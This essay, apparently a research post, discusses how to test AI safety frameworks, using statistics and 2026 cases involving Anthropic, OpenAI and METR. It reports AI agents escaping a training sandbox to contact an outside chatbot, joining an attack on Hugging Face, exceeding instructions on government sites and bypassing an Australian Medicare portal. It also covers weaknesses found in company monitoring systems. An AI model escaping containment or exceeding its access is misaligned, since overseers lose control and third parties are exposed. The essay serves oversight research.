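A panel that grades frameworks could keep a record of this kind with little extra work. Along with each grade, every member would privately answer a set of questions that will resolve within six to 24 months, the period that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends for AI tournaments. For example:

- What will the company's next model score on a named test of hacking skill?
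- Will an outside team get past the model's biological safeguards within 90 days of launch?
- Will the company weaken its commitment to pause development within a year?

It would have been useful in 2024 to ask reviewers how likely companies were to weaken their promises, because many have since done so. A reviewer who had put the chance at 5 per cent would now have reason to trust such promises less, and so would anyone relying on that reviewer's grades.

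The questions would have to concern events that somebody will observe. "Will the model cause a serious incident?" is a poor choice if only the company is looking for incidents, and questions about whether staff followed the framework may require an audit. The panel's own decision would also affect whether some questions can be resolved. If members refuse to approve a model and the company withholds it, nobody will find out whether its safeguards would have held in public use. The record would then cover mainly the models the panel approved, so excessive caution would be harder to detect than excessive leniency. Asking the panel to forecast laboratory test results as well would reduce this problem, because the company can run those tests whether or not it releases the model.

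Scores would take time to accumulate. Twenty questions per edition of a twice-yearly index would give each reviewer 80 answers in two years, but many would be right or wrong together, depending on the general pace of AI progress. Organisers could use the answers sooner by comparing them with a trend line and with forecasts from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that these systems now roughly match superforecasters on that benchmark. If a reviewer expects much slower progress than both the trend line and the AI forecasts, the organisers can ask why before they publish the grade.

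## Testing whether a safety framework works

Organisers could score reviewers' forecasts within a year or two. Scoring the frameworks is harder, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, which are rare. A company that has never caused one may have an excellent framework, but it may also have been lucky or had models too weak to do much damage. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, but found only limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice.

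### What an uneventful record shows

Suppose every release of a new model has the same chance p of leading to a catastrophe, whatever happened with earlier releases. The chance that n releases in a row pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation on the right the rule of three and use it as a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk. After 20 uneventful releases, the risk could still be about 14 per cent per release. (The rule of three gives 15 per cent because it slightly overestimates the bound when n is small.) Showing that the risk is below 1 per cent takes about 300 uneventful releases. A company that released ten models a year would need 30 years, and few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per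 release.

Real releases are weaker evidence than this, because they are neither independent nor alike. Companies reuse training methods, safeguards and staff from one model to the next, so all 20 models may share a single undiscovered flaw. The models also become more capable. If only the last three could have caused a catastrophe, the other 17 did not test the framework, and the upper bound rises to 63 per cent. Releases may also be the wrong thing to count, since a model can do harm before its release, during training or while only the company's staff are using it.

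A low rate of catastrophe would not show that the framework was responsible. Suppose the risk of catastrophe per release is 1 per cent without a framework and 0.5 per cent with one. Researchers would need about 4,700 releases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Signs that come sooner

A framework also commits a company to many smaller actions, which investigators can check within months. They can look for near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and plant faults to see whether anyone notices.

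| What to check | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Did the threshold trigger before the capability appeared elsewhere? | Outsiders find the capability, or an incident reveals it, before the company declares the threshold met |
| Did the promised action follow? | The deadline passes without the action, or the company rewrites the promise once the threshold is met |
| Did independent testers confirm the company's findings? | Testers who see the same evidence reach a materially different conclusion, or the company withholds evidence they need |
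| Did staff and monitoring systems catch planted faults? | They miss more than a share fixed in advance, or miss the same fault again after a repair |
| Did the company detect near misses? | Outsiders notice first, or the company finds out long after the event |

Investigators learn more from failures than from passes. If a company ignores its own deadline, part of its argument for safety no longer holds, but a company that meets every deadline may still have set its thresholds too high. A company can also easily declare a threshold met if doing so doesn't require it to do anything difficult, so the first two checks should be considered together. The last check concerns who noticed near misses and when, rather than how many there were, because a rising count could mean either that the models are behaving worse or that the company is looking harder for problems.

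Before looking at a case, investigators should write down what would count as a failure of the framework. Nobody did this for the events of 2026, so any verdict on them is made with hindsight.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to something like faster growth in computing power.

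On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, a periodic document in which it makes its case about how large the risks from its models are. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the evaluation organisation, also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

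METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's measurements are too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic's progress had reached the threshold of twice its earlier pace. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with growth over the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall. Anthropic could address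 the imprecision by stating in advance how to treat an uncertain result, for example by counting the threshold as met once the upper end of the interval reaches two.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

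This is a mixed result for the framework. The threshold triggered while METR still considered the risk of catastrophe low, as an early warning should. But if METR is right about July, the warning came almost four months late, which at twice the earlier pace means about eight months' worth of progress. The policy's wording also makes the August statement harder to defend, because Anthropic only had to *expect* a doubling. Measuring 1.97 on current models would not have been a reason to hold back if the company already expected the next ones to exceed two.

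METR independently confirmed the risk report's finding that the risk was low, but not its finding that the threshold was still out of reach. A reader told only that "outside evaluators agreed with the risk report" would have missed this disagreement.

Outsiders also cannot tell why Anthropic made its declaration. METR's review may have prompted it, since the review was published five days before the amended filing, but a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks whatever its safety policy requires. The declaration does not by itself show that Anthropic changed its safeguards or postponed anything as a result, so we still don't know whether the company took the action it promised.

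### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause is a better test of whether action follows, because the company had published a time limit a month earlier. In July, its AI agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new monitoring rules. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected concerning activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would be paged and were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

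TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

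Detection therefore worked, and faster than OpenAI had promised, but the response failed. If the escape counted as a breach of a critical boundary, as seems natural, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. The containment had also failed, although OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its riskier workloads and the internet only 33 days before. OpenAI had said this work was still under way, so the new barriers may have been weak or not yet in place everywhere.

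The company then went further than stopping one run and suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The model involved would not resume training, and OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment work.

OpenAI's 11-day halt is evidence that the company will accept some delay for safety, but it is weaker evidence that its *Preparedness Framework* works. The framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, and on 7 August the company had determined that its Astra models might have reached that level for hacking. But the pause followed a containment failure, not a test result, and OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

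OpenAI had other reasons to pause. It faced a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack and had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Its president was due at a White House event on AI the following week. It might have paused under any other framework, or without one.

The conditions for resuming were hard for outsiders to check. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company as promising to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to OpenAI. In the same period, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders would learn more from this delay if they knew what standard the model had missed.

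OpenAI now reports that its frontier training runs have no live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider could test the 35-second figure by issuing halt orders at random times and recording how long each job takes to stop. The failed shutdown in September is a good reason to run this test before relying on the figure.

### Planted faults and unnoticed gaps

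Outsiders have already tested some companies' internal monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents and found weaknesses in it (METR, 2026). METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research ran a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. By the standard in the table, both companies learned something useful but neither has passed yet, because passing requires someone to plant similar faults again after the repair.

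A much simpler planted test would have caught a serious lapse at Anthropic. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers, programs meant to block any help with building a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on some of the company's traffic from then until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its risk assessment after finding it.

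The users were contractors, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it would have been in a public product, but it lasted eleven months. If staff had sent one forbidden test question a month through every route to the model, they would have found the gap within weeks. The panel that graded nine companies gave Anthropic's framework the best grade a month before the disclosure, after reading about a safeguard that was not fully switched on for part of the period.

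In a comparable case, TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, so this looks like a near miss. Whether detection failed depends on when the company first knew. If it knew in June, the failure was in disclosure, which calls for a different remedy.

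### What reviewers inside a company can see

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much access can add. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

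Mowshowitz points out that someone who plots only public models can argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress has stayed the same. That argument is very hard to sustain once unreleased internal models are included. Brinsa adds that METR could use the date each model became available to most employees, whereas outsiders see only launches. A model can be used for months to help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

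Access to non-public material can also expose ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) used some of this material to review Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report's case that Anthropic's models could not yet automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer is 6 per cent of a sample of 16, and nobody could have found the error from the published summary.

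METR's verdict on the February report also shows how to endorse something precisely. The evaluators agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. They would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including their own tests of the model, persuaded them. They could not have expressed both judgements in a single vote to approve or reject the report.

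METR's access had substantial limits, however. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR did not ask for or receive direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

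METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing it could worsen the race that worries both organisations. But the redactions also prevent readers from checking the conclusion, so they still face the questions about trusting experts that the evaluators' access was supposed to reduce.

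Readers need to know the terms of each review, because they differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because the public would not hear of a review that a company had blocked. For the November documents, METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

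METR describes itself as funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. An evaluator that needs the company's permission for its next study has a reason to soften its criticism in this one. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider questions about the field's independence and the state of its science, as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

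A second team with the same access would help with several of these problems. If it reached its own estimate before seeing METR's, the public would learn how much the estimate depends on which team makes it, without seeing any confidential figures.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An evaluation can reduce risk only if someone acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that this happens. They extracted 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks.

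Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of these (86 per cent). A response counted only if the company had documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

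The study recorded a response to 14 per cent of the warnings, which is best read as a minimum. Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86 per cent. A company may fix a flaw quietly, either to avoid embarrassment or to avoid alerting attackers to the weakness, and the study would record no response. Companies have also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

Some companies publicly credit outside testers. OpenAI has said that testers from Britain's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of its classifiers. Public attribution is therefore feasible, at least after the company has dealt with the problem.

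The missing records make it harder to judge a framework. A framework that relies on outside testing assumes that companies fix the problems testers find, but for most significant findings nobody outside the company can confirm that this happened. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements, modelled on those sectors, for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up. As a cheap first step, evaluators could repeat each test that produced an adverse result six months later and publish whether the result had changed, which would detect unannounced fixes as well as announced ones.

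### Comparing panel grades with measured behaviour

None of this evidence shows whether companies with highly graded frameworks have safer models. To test that, researchers could take the framework grades from an index such as the Future of Life Institute's and measure how each company's models behave about six months later. They might give the models long tasks as agents and count unauthorised actions, or hire attackers to get past the biological safeguards and record how long it takes. The testers should not know the grades, and the researchers should publish their outcome measures and adjustments in advance, because using a different outcome measure reversed the conclusion about the Global Health Security Index.

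Some of the measurements may already exist. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But Mistral, which releases its models' weights, got an F for having no framework. If companies like it score badly on both measures, grades will correlate with behaviour even if frameworks make no difference. The researchers would have to adjust for whether weights are open and for general capability, and each adjustment would leave less information in the data for estimating the effect of frameworks.

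Nine companies is a very small sample. If the study found a correlation of 0.5 between grades and good behaviour, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the result would be compatible with a strong relationship, no relationship or a modest one in the wrong direction. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would have only about a one in four chance of reaching statistical significance. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 29 companies, more than there are at the frontier. Four of the nine also have no framework, and with the remaining five the interval would run from −0.68 to 0.96.

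Testing more models from each company would measure more precisely how Anthropic's or Meta's models behave, but it would not solve this problem because the number of frameworks would stay the same.

A better approach is to study promises instead of companies. Most frameworks contain many separate commitments. A panel could estimate the probability that a company will keep each one, and auditors could check a year later. If nine companies had each made 20 checkable promises, there would be 180 results. A company would tend to keep or break its promises together, and if the correlation between them were 0.3, the 180 results would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. That is still a small sample, but it is three times as large as in a comparison of companies, and the study would also show which kinds of promise reviewers judge well. The four companies without frameworks would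 have to contribute pledges they had made elsewhere or drop out, and losing them would cut the 27 to about 15.
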